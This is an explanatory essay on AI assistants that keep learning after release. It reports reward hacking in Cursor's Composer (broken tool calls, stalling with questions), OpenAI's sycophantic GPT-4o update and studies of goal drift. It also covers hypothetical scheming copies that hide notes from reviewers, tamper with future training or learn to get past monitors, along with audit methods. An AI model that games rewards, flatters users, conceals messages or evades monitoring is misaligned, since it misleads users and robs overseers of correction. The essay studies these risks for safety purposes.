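Customers also have to consider who may own their data later. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, engineers at Cursor discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced a personal agent that August. An investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX. But a customer who was comfortable with a small coding company learning from its work might not want a company that builds general AI models to have the same data.

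### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. Composer's first method used invalid tool calls. A tool call is a command an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by sending a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

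Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. A broken tool call has a reward of 0, so it scores better even though it does nothing for the user. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

The second method was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which Composer learned to do because part of the reward depended on its edits. This was harder to recognize because a good programmer also asks questions when a request is ambiguous. The reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. Cursor's staff noticed the problem because they were monitoring that share, and they changed the reward function.

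Both tricks resemble what Cursor deliberately taught Tab, which earns a reward of 0 when it shows no suggestion. Staying silent is fine for Tab because the programmer can keep typing, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug expects it to try. The accounting firm could easily make the same mistake by penalizing its assistant for errors but not for handing a difficult account to an employee. The assistant may then learn to hand over more and more accounts.

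The second trick could also inflate the results of a live trial, because a model that avoids difficult edits will tend to have a larger share of its remaining edits stay in the code. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they ran the trial before or after fixing the reward, so part of the 2.28% improvement may have come from the trick. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because people who wanted an edit and got an unnecessary question would often complain, and complaints fell.

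### Which faults users would notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work and will object, so Cursor can treat each attempted hack as a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

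The argument is weakest on that condition, because both hacks happened when the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, but the post doesn't explain how anyone discovered the broken tool calls. Cursor caught both of these hacks, so they can't be used to estimate what share of hacks it catches.

Cursor's staff can also find reward hacking in simulations. During Composer 2.5's training, the model reconstructed deleted code from a leftover cache file, and in another case it decompiled a program to recover a missing interface. Cursor found both by using AI agents as monitoring tools. Earlier, while training Composer 2, staff noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal instead of its other tools. User complaints are useful, but in most of these cases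 the company found the problem because it was already monitoring the model's behavior.

Users are best at noticing faults that interrupt their work right away. Composer currently gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw discovered six months later would come too late to affect the reward. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release more than 850 versions in those six months. The longest of the laboratory experiments on safety covered only five updates, which Cursor could release in about a day.

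An agent can also produce a good result by a bad method. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, explains that a code change can pass its tests even if the agent arrived at it illegitimately, for example by copying the answer from the project's history or tampering with the tests. A programmer who checks only the result could miss this too. The paper's remedy is to monitor the agent's steps and reduce the reward when they match a risky pattern.

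Other faults may harm someone who isn't giving feedback, such as a client whose accounts the assistant checked only by their totals. Longer tasks might help a little. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often but more clearly when they judge a complete outcome, and Cassano expects the training cycle to get longer as a result. But even a complete set of accounts can contain faults that the person who requested it doesn't notice.

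### When users like the fault

Flattery is especially hard to correct with user feedback because many people reward it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this problem in GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. In each update, it trained the model with several reward signals, which measured, for example, whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful.

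For its April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the honest answer's advantage is

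$$0.2(1-w) - 0.3w = 0.2 - 0.5w$$

With the same two signals, the honest answer still scores 0.05 higher than the flattering one at a weight of 30%, but 0.05 lower at 50%. The ratings may still be useful for finding answers that went wrong in other ways.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's automated test results had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it.

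The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please raters should do well on such a test. Cursor's trial may have a milder form of this problem, since Cursor trains Composer partly on what happens to its edits and then measures success partly by whether the edits survive.

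OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made it clear that the model's flattery was a problem. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each chat, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

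This partly supports Cursor's argument, because wide use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But users' ratings had also helped cause the fault. People can enjoy one flattering answer and still dislike an assistant that flatters them constantly. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but a vendor that updates its model every few hours can't wait weeks to learn whether users are still satisfied.

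OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the assistant's flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. The later experiments with memory profiles also had mixed results.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let interested users test some updates early. Human testers can do this work when updates are months apart, but they would have much less time in a five-hour cycle, so Cursor has to rely mainly on automated tests for each new checkpoint.

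### How the goblins spread

In a less harmful episode at OpenAI, a habit that the company rewarded while training a ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy" spread beyond that personality. The reward didn't come from users' ratings, but a vendor that pools lessons from many customers could have the same problem if a habit that one group likes starts to appear in everyone's answers.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. A few months later, the words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation connected them with the Nerdy personality.

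ChatGPT's Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as a response outside that setting. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems during training and found that the reward for a nerdy style tended to favor answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

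The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but as mentions of the creatures increased under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. They remained much rarer there because they had started from a lower level. OpenAI also found many examples mentioning the creatures in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It had trained on some of its models' own answers, which could strengthen the habit and pass it on to later models.

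OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblin mentions disappeared. Its explanation is still fairly convincing, because the reward directly favored these words and mentions rose together in both conditions. The evidence is weaker on how much of the spread came from the original reward and how much came from reusing the models' answers.

The accounting firm might find it much harder to trace a habit that reached it through pooled learning. OpenAI could search for "goblin", but no single word identifies a tendency to accept weak evidence or skip a check. That kind of tendency may spread less easily, though, than a habit of using certain words.

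OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins, and filtered those mentions out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy setting, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress them.

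## Arguments that learning in use could change an assistant's goals

ChatGPT's goblins were a harmless verbal habit, but some AI safety researchers think learning in use could also change an assistant's goals, meaning the outcomes it works toward. Their argument is plausible, and it applies to persistent memory as well as weight updates, because a stored note can change how an assistant applies the values it already has. The experimental evidence is much weaker. It mostly concerns habits or what models write about themselves, and none of it shows an assistant picking up a dangerous goal from ordinary work.

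Habits and goals need different remedies. Suppose the accounting firm's assistant has started checking only the totals in the accounts it reviews. If this is a habit, the firm can fix it by telling the assistant to check every line. But if the assistant now aims to finish without complaints, it may follow that instruction and skip a different step next month.

### New beliefs and unchanged values

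In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) compares an assistant without memory to a person with severe amnesia who keeps old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but a supervisor would have to keep adding the subtleties that other people pick up on the job. Memory also saves money, since an agent can reuse a difficult solution instead of repeating the reasoning. Herd therefore expects employers to want agents that remember.

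Memory that stores where to file a report could also store the conclusion that AI agents are a kind of person. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people might then start protecting other AI agents from its users, even though its values had not changed. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

A more ordinary belief could have a similar effect at the accounting firm. Suppose the assistant values finishing an account on time at 1 point and an error at −10 points. Checking every line prevents errors but makes the account late, so it scores 0. If the assistant believes that comparing only the totals lets an error through 20% of the time, this shortcut has an expected score of $1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1$, so it checks every line. After a year without complaints, it uses its notes to estimate the risk at 2%.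 The shortcut's expected score is now $1 - 0.02 \times 10 = 0.8$, so the assistant takes it. It still gives errors the same weight, and its new belief may be false, because its notes don't include errors that nobody found.

This part of the argument assumes only that an agent stores its conclusions and later acts on them, without any weight updates. As Herd points out, this process is also hard to block because no clear line separates useful lessons from ones that change how an agent applies its values. A filter could catch a note about whether AI agents are people, but the note about the 2% risk looks like ordinary experience.

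Herd's evidence was weak. It was mainly reports that some chatbots had claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and that models talking to each other at length had made radical statements. Herd hadn't checked these reports closely and called for proper experiments. Herd also knew of no agent at the time that directed its own long-term learning. ChatGPT now comes closer to this, since it chooses most of what it saves about its users.

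### Lessons that spread beyond the job

A 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong develops the argument further. One of its essays, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an assistant's goals could change:

- The developer loses control over how the assistant generalizes from what it learns.
- The assistant reasons about its goals and revises them.
- Goals spread between copies of the assistant through shared memory or shared weight updates.

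According to the essay, all three are much more dangerous if nobody can read the updates and nothing limits how far they can move the assistant from the version its developer tested.

The first problem arises because a developer can choose training tasks and remove those that reward bad behavior, but can't do the same with the work in a customer's office. Learning on the job is effectively more training, with the objective of doing that job well. People change in this way too. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The essay also cites an experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. This would satisfy the student, but it also gave the agent practice at concealment.

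Learning in use can change an assistant's goals only if lessons from one task affect its behavior in others. Weight updates can do this, since Springer and colleagues found that training on bad medical or financial advice made models more broadly harmful. Memory can also cause lessons to spread too far. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness, then tasks where those traits should not have mattered. With these memories, the models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The researchers repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios as a stress test, so everyday rates are probably lower. The result is also closer to a misplaced habit than a new goal.

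Undoing a change may require more than restoring an assistant's original instructions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that emphasized quick, decisive answers. While the second description was active, the agent built up memories of users who liked speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the first description but kept the memories. A score for decisiveness, which had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

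$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The test used one small model and five tasks, and another model did the scoring. It also had no condition in which the agent kept its careful description while hearing from the same users. The agent may just have remembered, as memory is meant to do, that its users wanted fast answers. Still, a firm that wants its assistant's old behavior back should restore the old memory along with the old instructions.

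### Reasoning about its own goals

The second route is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that we should maximize welfare. The process can lead people to care more about animals, but in an extreme form it could also lead them to justify killing to end suffering.

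*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives several reasons why an assistant might reason about its goals. Its goals may conflict, for example when a helpful answer could cause harm, or its instructions may not cover a new situation. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will endorse its values after thinking them over. An assistant without memory loses its conclusions when the chat ends, but one that learns can store them and build on them.

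The argument is weakest where it moves from an assistant thinking about its methods to an assistant questioning its basic goals. An assistant may have to decide whether reconciling a particular account is worth the time, but it can do that without asking why it should follow the firm's instructions at all. The essay acknowledges that it's less obvious whether an assistant's doubts would reach its highest-level goals. They seem more likely to do so in an agent with a vague, open-ended assignment than in one that prepares monthly reports.

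Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested something close to this by letting six models rewrite their own system prompts, or standing instructions. Each model began with an empty prompt and could revise it, test the new version and decide when to stop. Across 54 runs, no model adopted a value oriented toward power-seeking or deception. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most of every model's runs.

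However, in 22 of the runs, the prompt lost words for at least one core value, such as helpfulness or safety, that an earlier version had included. Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to make itself happier, shortened its prompt to "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In 8 of the 18 runs with that instruction, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user to help.

Dropping a word from the prompt may make little difference, because the weights stayed fixed and the model was still a trained assistant. In one run, GPT-4o revised its prompt about 100 times. Stroganov compared answers from before and after 20 of these revisions, and a blind judge couldn't reliably tell which was better for any of the 20. The experiment is therefore mildly reassuring about what models write when asked to improve themselves, but it doesn't test whether a year of work would change how they behave.

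In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters, from helpful to ruthless, in a simulated world where water was scarce. After collecting enough important memories, a character could reflect on them and revise its stated values and moral limits. In a short test, five characters did so when reflection was easy to trigger, and only one did when it was hard. In a longer pilot, 27 of the 111 new moral limits, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy," were about self-deception.

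A few characters also added limits that protected others. The model's original training may have caused this, in which case reflection pulled the characters back toward the developer's values. Ng and colleagues say they can't tell without running the same simulation with no assigned characters. They also warn that a revised self-description doesn't prove a model has acquired a lasting value.

Some evidence suggests that trained values override instructions that conflict with them. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to break rules that went against strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than rules that supported them. The material that accumulated during the work was one factor in this. Employers would usually welcome this preference for security, but it also means an agent may gradually stop following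 a legitimate instruction that conflicts with its trained values.

### Goals that spread between copies

If many copies of an assistant at the same company share a memory, one copy's conclusion can influence all of them. This already happens on a small scale when several coding agents read the same file of project notes. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* explains why this could favor dangerous goals. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that give later copies the same goal. A copy that only wants to finish today's report has no such reason, so its goal doesn't spread this way.

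Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI systems working against their developers, describes a hypothetical assistant that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but now and then it leaves a note, in a form people can't read, that makes later copies care more about the issue. Eventually the concern could become strong enough that the assistant secretly tampers with the training of future models.

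Such notes can spread like an infection. If each note leads to an average of 1.1 new ones, after 50 rounds there are about 117 times as many ($1.1^{50} \approx 117$). If reviewers remove a third of the notes before another copy reads them, the average falls to about 0.73 and the notes die out. Reviewers therefore don't have to find every bad note, but they do have to recognize the ones they see, and a copy with the goal of preserving its notes would try to make them look harmless.

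A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubted that such values would spread through text. The commenter argued that, with the weights of a model like Claude or GPT, a note that turns the model into a schemer would be very hard to find, even for someone looking for one. Notes that encourage sloppy work or cheating on a score would spread more easily because they bring benefits sooner. Alex Mallen, who wrote the essay, replied that an assistant at work has more reason to think ahead than a model in training, because its project continues and later copies of the assistant can affect that project.

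The reader's prediction fits current evidence better than Mallen's argument does. Composer learned to avoid bad scores, and agents in other experiments reused bad methods from their notes, but Mallen acknowledged there were no clear examples of the spread he feared. His argument may become stronger as companies give assistants longer projects.

One agent's goal drift can pass to another through text, even if neither agent seeks influence. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under direct pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. A company that moves its old assistant's notes to a better model may therefore pass on the old model's faults along with its experience.

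Storing an assistant's instructions and memories as text also makes the assistant easier to copy. An agent that could move them to another computer could start a new agent with the same character, without stealing the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts this as a disadvantage of text but considers unreadable shared memory the greater danger.

### Safety training would no longer come last

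Developers now do much of their safety work near the end of training, then test the model and freeze its weights. These later stages have a chance to correct anything bad the model learned earlier, and no further training follows to undo the correction. The same essay calls this the last-mover advantage. With continual learning, the most recent lessons come from customers. Chan similarly warned in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, that many alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change.

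If an assistant kept learning after release, tests before release would reveal less about the version people use. Leaving dangerous information out of the training data would also offer less protection, because a malicious user could teach it to the assistant in small pieces that each look too harmless to trigger a filter. Today's assistants can already look up such information, but they can absorb only a limited amount in one session.

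A separate model that monitors the assistant could also become less effective. If the assistant learns from the monitor's decisions, it is in effect training to get past the monitor. The essay suggests not training the assistant on actions the monitor rejects. This helps, but an assistant trained only on approved actions still learns what gets approved, including any bad actions the monitor missed.

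The experiments in which harmless training weakened refusals are good evidence that safety training loses the advantage of coming last when an assistant's weights are updated in use. The case is weaker for notes, because they leave the safety training in the weights and deleting them restores the original assistant. But while a note is in the context window, it can outweigh that training in a particular answer.

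A vendor could also repeat safety training after the model learns from use, so that safety training again comes last. The essay proposes a small amount of character training, which teaches a model stable values and ways of behaving, before each updated version goes back to users. This step would fit naturally into Cursor's cycle, since the company already tests each version before release, but an assistant that updated its own weights between tasks would have no natural place for it.

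### Readable notes and a stable character

If an assistant stores what it learns as text, people can look for worrying changes before they cause harm. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts this readable memory as a possible safety benefit, because a monitor could examine what the assistant knows as well as what it does. Memories of past work could also help an honest assistant explain its decisions.

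A reviewer can see what an agent stored without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions, so Tallam rates memory as only moderately observable. Redwood Research adds that models may be able to hide messages in ordinary text. It suggests monitoring the assistant with a second copy that can't access the shared memory. That copy couldn't pick up a bad goal from the notes, but it might miss a bad action because it lacks the background.

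A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that an assistant's choice of what to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because those choices are harder to fake. The thousands of entries that ChatGPT saved without being asked suggest there could be plenty of material to study. But vendors train and instruct their assistants on what to save, so the entries partly reflect the vendors' choices. An assistant that knew people were reading its notes could also choose what to save with those readers in mind.

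Stronger character training would help against both bad lessons and bad conclusions, and the LessWrong essay expresses cautious optimism that such training will improve. Stroganov's results offer some support, since the models kept returning to similar values. In long coding sessions, however, *ContextEcho* (2026) found that 17 of 23 models drifted from their usual character by at least 0.30 on the benchmark's scale, and summarizing the session didn't reliably reset them. The transcripts mostly came from other models, and the drift was mostly in the models' self-descriptions and tone, so the result doesn't show that their goals changed.

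A character that resists all change would create another problem because, as *Inherited Goal Drift* points out, an agent that holds firmly to its goals may also resist correction. If the developer made a mistake, continual learning could let a vendor correct it soon after someone discovers it. Ideally, the assistant would accept changes from its developer and resist those from a careless customer, but the experiments with notes and weight updates don't suggest that current methods can reliably separate the two.

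### Amodei's case for fixed weights

Another option is not to build assistants that learn in use. In *Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?*, a New York Times interview published on February 12, 2026, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei whether millions of interacting agents could lose their alignment with human values. Amodei answered that the agents' weights were fixed, so although they met a huge number of situations, "the alignment is a constant thing." He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, was not sure it was needed, and suggested that doing without it might be one way to make AI safe. He was skeptical about international treaties, but thought an agreement to avoid one path was at least not "dead on arrival."

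But Claude also has persistent memory, and in experiments by Dabas and colleagues, memory alone changed how models with fixed weights did unrelated tasks. Amodei's claim is therefore too strong for an assistant with memory, unless alignment refers only to the weights.

A ban on weight updates after release would still prevent the changes that are hardest to read and reverse. It would block much of the first route to different goals, though an assistant could store its conclusions and share them with other copies. Banning memory as well would block those routes too, but it would remove features that hundreds of millions of people may already use.

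In his interview with Patel the same month, Amodei said that Anthropic was working on continual learning. The two statements are compatible, since a company can develop a method and later agree not to use it. But he also described the pressure to survive economically while keeping Anthropic's values as "incredible," which makes it doubtful that one company would hold back alone for long.

The cost of giving up weight updates depends on how much value they add beyond notes. Suppose an assistant without memory is worth $6,000 a month to a customer, one with good notes is worth $9,500, and one with both notes and weight updates is worth $10,000. Giving up weight updates then costs the customer $500 a month, which some companies might accept for an assistant that is easier to check. If notes raised the value only to $7,000, the cost would be $3,000, and many customers would leave for a vendor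 that offered both. Amodei's safety proposal is therefore much more realistic if he is right that long context and broad training provide most of the value than if Patel is right that they don't, in which case some vendor will probably sell assistants that provide the rest.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that the leading companies will publicly release assistants with unlimited, unreadable updates. It expects open-source developers to do so once the technology is common, which could push the leading companies to follow if those assistants are much more capable. Otherwise, the leading companies might keep their strongest learning systems for internal research and a few trusted partners, and regularly release fixed, tested copies to everyone else. This would be safer for customers, but the systems that are hardest to check would be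 working on the company's own research, where a bad goal could affect later models.

A treaty would also have to define continual learning. Many vendors train their next model on customers' data, and few people would call a yearly release continual learning, but Cursor did much the same thing every five hours. A rule could set a minimum time between updates and require full testing of each one, which would allow quarterly retraining but not updates every few hours.

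## Why audits become harder when the system keeps changing

Auditors check a system's safety or legality but don't operate it. They can't fully test every version of a product on Cursor's five-hour update cycle, or every state of an assistant that writes new memories for each customer every day. One round of tests before release covers only the start of such a product's life, but auditors can still learn a lot from samples and good records.

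### What a test before release assumes

Before a major release, a developer or a government institute usually tests one version of a model and reports the results. The report helps customers only if they use that version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to explain how this condition can fail.

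CodeBot passes its safety tests, and then its weights change as programmers accept, reject and correct its suggestions. Legitimate questions from security researchers about software flaws make it better at exploiting them. Because users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, it also learns to refuse less often. Six months later, the safety test report no longer describes the model in use, although no one attacked CodeBot or decided to change it.

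The experiments in which harmless training weakened refusals make this fairly plausible. More speculatively, CodeBot might learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and become more careful when it gets them. Repeating the tests wouldn't help much then, because the results would show only how CodeBot behaves during tests.

The essay treats memory as a lesser problem than weight updates because it is easier to repair, but memory also makes test results less reliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current tests assume a system behaves the same way over time and for every user, and memory breaks both assumptions. In experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the same requests caused more violations as the memory grew. A test with an empty memory is therefore poor evidence of how an assistant behaves after a year at a medical practice.

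### How many tests an auditor would need

Suppose testers choose 3,000 requests independently and at random from an assistant's normal work, and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the assistant handles a million requests a day, this still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. The estimate also applies only to the version they tested, with the memory it had at the time.

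A vendor that releases a version every five hours makes about 1,750 versions a year, and running 3,000 tests on each would mean about 5.3 million tests. If the vendor also has 1,000 customers whose stored memories change daily, those memories produce 365,000 different states in a year, which would need about 1.1 billion tests. At a hypothetical 10 cents per test, the vendor would pay around $530,000 to test every version and $110 million to test every memory state. Tests of agents can cost far more than 10 cents, and a test that takes eight hours can't finish before the next version comes out.

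The number of model versions to audit could grow much larger. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan considers a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce about 263 million versions a year.

An auditor who only wants the average failure rate can test a random sample instead of every state. It is enough to test 3,000 random pairs over the year, or about eight a day, each made up of one customer's assistant on one day and one typical request. If no test fails, the average failure rate is below about 0.1%, with the same 95% confidence as before.

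A low average failure rate can hide serious problems for a single customer. If one customer's assistant fails every time and the other 999 never fail, the average failure rate is 0.1%. That customer might be a medical practice whose assistant keeps confusing two patients.

To estimate how many states are unsafe, the auditor has to test each chosen state thoroughly. If 300 randomly chosen states all pass, the auditor can again be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 365,000 are unsafe. This takes 900,000 tests, less than a thousandth of the number needed to test every state. But 1% is still 3,650 states, equivalent to ten customers having an unsafe assistant all year. An auditor should probably test more often where a mistake would do the most harm, such as in medicine, and accept less certainty about assistants that format spreadsheets.

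### Regression tests and limits on change

A vendor can also run a small, fixed set of regression tests after every update to check that nothing important has become worse. With 200 tests per version, the vendor in the example would run about 350,000 tests a year.

A set of 200 tests easily misses rare failures. If an update raises the failure rate to 0.5%, 200 independent tests have only a 63% chance of finding even one failure. The vendor also has to compare each version with the original one to catch gradual declines. If it only checks that a score falls by no more than 0.1 points from the previous version, the score could fall by 10 points over 100 updates, or about three weeks, without failing the check.

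Regression tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

A system that keeps learning may also learn from the tests. Chan warns that models could adapt to tests that a vendor runs repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into training. Computer scientist Yejin Choi noted in Transformer that machine learning students are taught early that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin." A vendor can turn learning off during a test and keep the test out of its training data. Both steps are harder when auditors want to test the live product without the vendor knowing which requests are theirs.

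The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests another check, which is to limit how far an assistant may move from the version that testers examined. If the two versions respond differently to at most a share $\varepsilon$ of requests, then

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{tested}} + \varepsilon$$

The guarantee is simple but nearly useless for an assistant meant to learn. If testers have shown that the failure rate is below 0.1% and want it to stay below 0.2%, the assistant may change its response to only one request in 1,000. An accounting firm could use up that allowance by teaching the assistant a few formatting rules. Allowing 5% of responses to change leaves more room to learn but guarantees only that the failure rate stays below 5.1%.

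Most changes will be harmless, so the limit makes more sense as a trigger for new tests than as proof of safety. It should also apply to changes in the assistant's behavior rather than to how far its weights move, because a small weight change in a sensitive direction can do a lot of damage.

Some checks work even when the right answer changes. Metamorphic testing, one of the methods that Chan thinks may still work, checks that changing an irrelevant detail doesn't change the result. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. At the accounting firm, an auditor could change a client's name but not its contract, and check that the assistant still counts the same active customers. This could reveal that the assistant had applied one client's definition to another, but an assistant that made the same mistake for every client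 would pass. Chan also suggests classifiers that use little compute to monitor a model's internal activity while it works, but says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

The Oxford essay suggests a more direct check. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update and might notice damage before the model's behavior changed. But current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, and the essay acknowledges that tools for tracking those features through thousands of updates don't exist yet.

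### Testing where a system is heading

These checks mostly find a problem after it has appeared. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study the whole path a system takes as it learns, which they call its trajectory. Evaluators would measure the system's capabilities at each point, along with its propensities, such as how often it refuses or tells the truth.

The first step is to run copies of the system in a sandbox, where they work for simulated users over many sessions. For an accounting assistant, testers might run 100 copies through a simulated year. Some copies would work for careful partners, others for partners who praise speed, and a few for someone trying to corrupt them. At regular intervals, the testers would pause learning and test each copy for leaks and skipped checks. At 300 tests per copy each month, the year would require 360,000 tests, about as many as the regression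 tests above.

The testers could use the results to estimate how often ordinary use makes an assistant unsafe, and how hard an attacker would have to work to make it unsafe. They could also use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a real customer's assistant will change. If the monitor predicts that an assistant will soon stop checking accounts properly, someone can intervene before a client receives a bad report.

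This would be very useful if it worked, but Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two serious obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the difference between two assistants starts at 0.001 on some scale and doubles every week. It reaches 1 after about ten weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only about three weeks.

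The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns. If users thank an assistant for quick answers, it may start giving quicker and less careful ones, and their continued thanks reinforce the habit. If one customer in 500 ends up with a harmful pattern of this kind, a sandbox with 100 copies has an 82% chance of missing it. Among 1,000 customers, about two would have it.

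A single example can prove that either problem exists, but good results in a sandbox can't rule it out, however many there are. Nobody yet knows how serious these problems are for real assistants. The order of a system's updates seems to matter at least somewhat, since the order of the training tasks affected how much safety Llama lost in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a method but don't report testing it. The working example they cite, by Bigelow and colleagues, predicts how a model's behavior changes as evidence accumulates in its context window, which is much easier than predicting how an assistant will change over a year of office work. Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend designing assistants to be predictable, for example by stopping them from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. A vendor could reset an assistant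 every three months and restore only the notes that a person has approved. The assistant would lose some useful experience, but an auditor would have to predict three months of change instead of several years.

### Finding the cause after something goes wrong

Consider an accounting firm whose client discovers in April that a report from January contained another client's revenue. To find the cause, an investigator would need:

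- The checkpoint, which fixes how the model responded to its input at the time. The current version may never make the same mistake.
- A memory snapshot from just before the report, to establish what the assistant had stored about both clients.
- The retrieved text and the rest of the context window, including the vendor's standing instructions. A stored note can't have affected the report if it never reached the model.
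- Logs of the assistant's actions and permissions. If the assistant opened the wrong client's folder, the cause may be an access setting and not its memory.

The investigator can then rerun the January task with the weight update, the memory, both, or neither. For example, the leak might occur in 1% of reruns with the original weights and no memory, 2% with the January weights alone, 3% with the January memory alone, and 30% with both. The main cause would then be the combination, since neither the weight update nor the memory would be very dangerous by itself. The investigator couldn't discover this without the old checkpoint.

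Rerunning the task once wouldn't be enough, because a model's responses are partly random. If the leak had a 2% chance of happening on each run, the investigator would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

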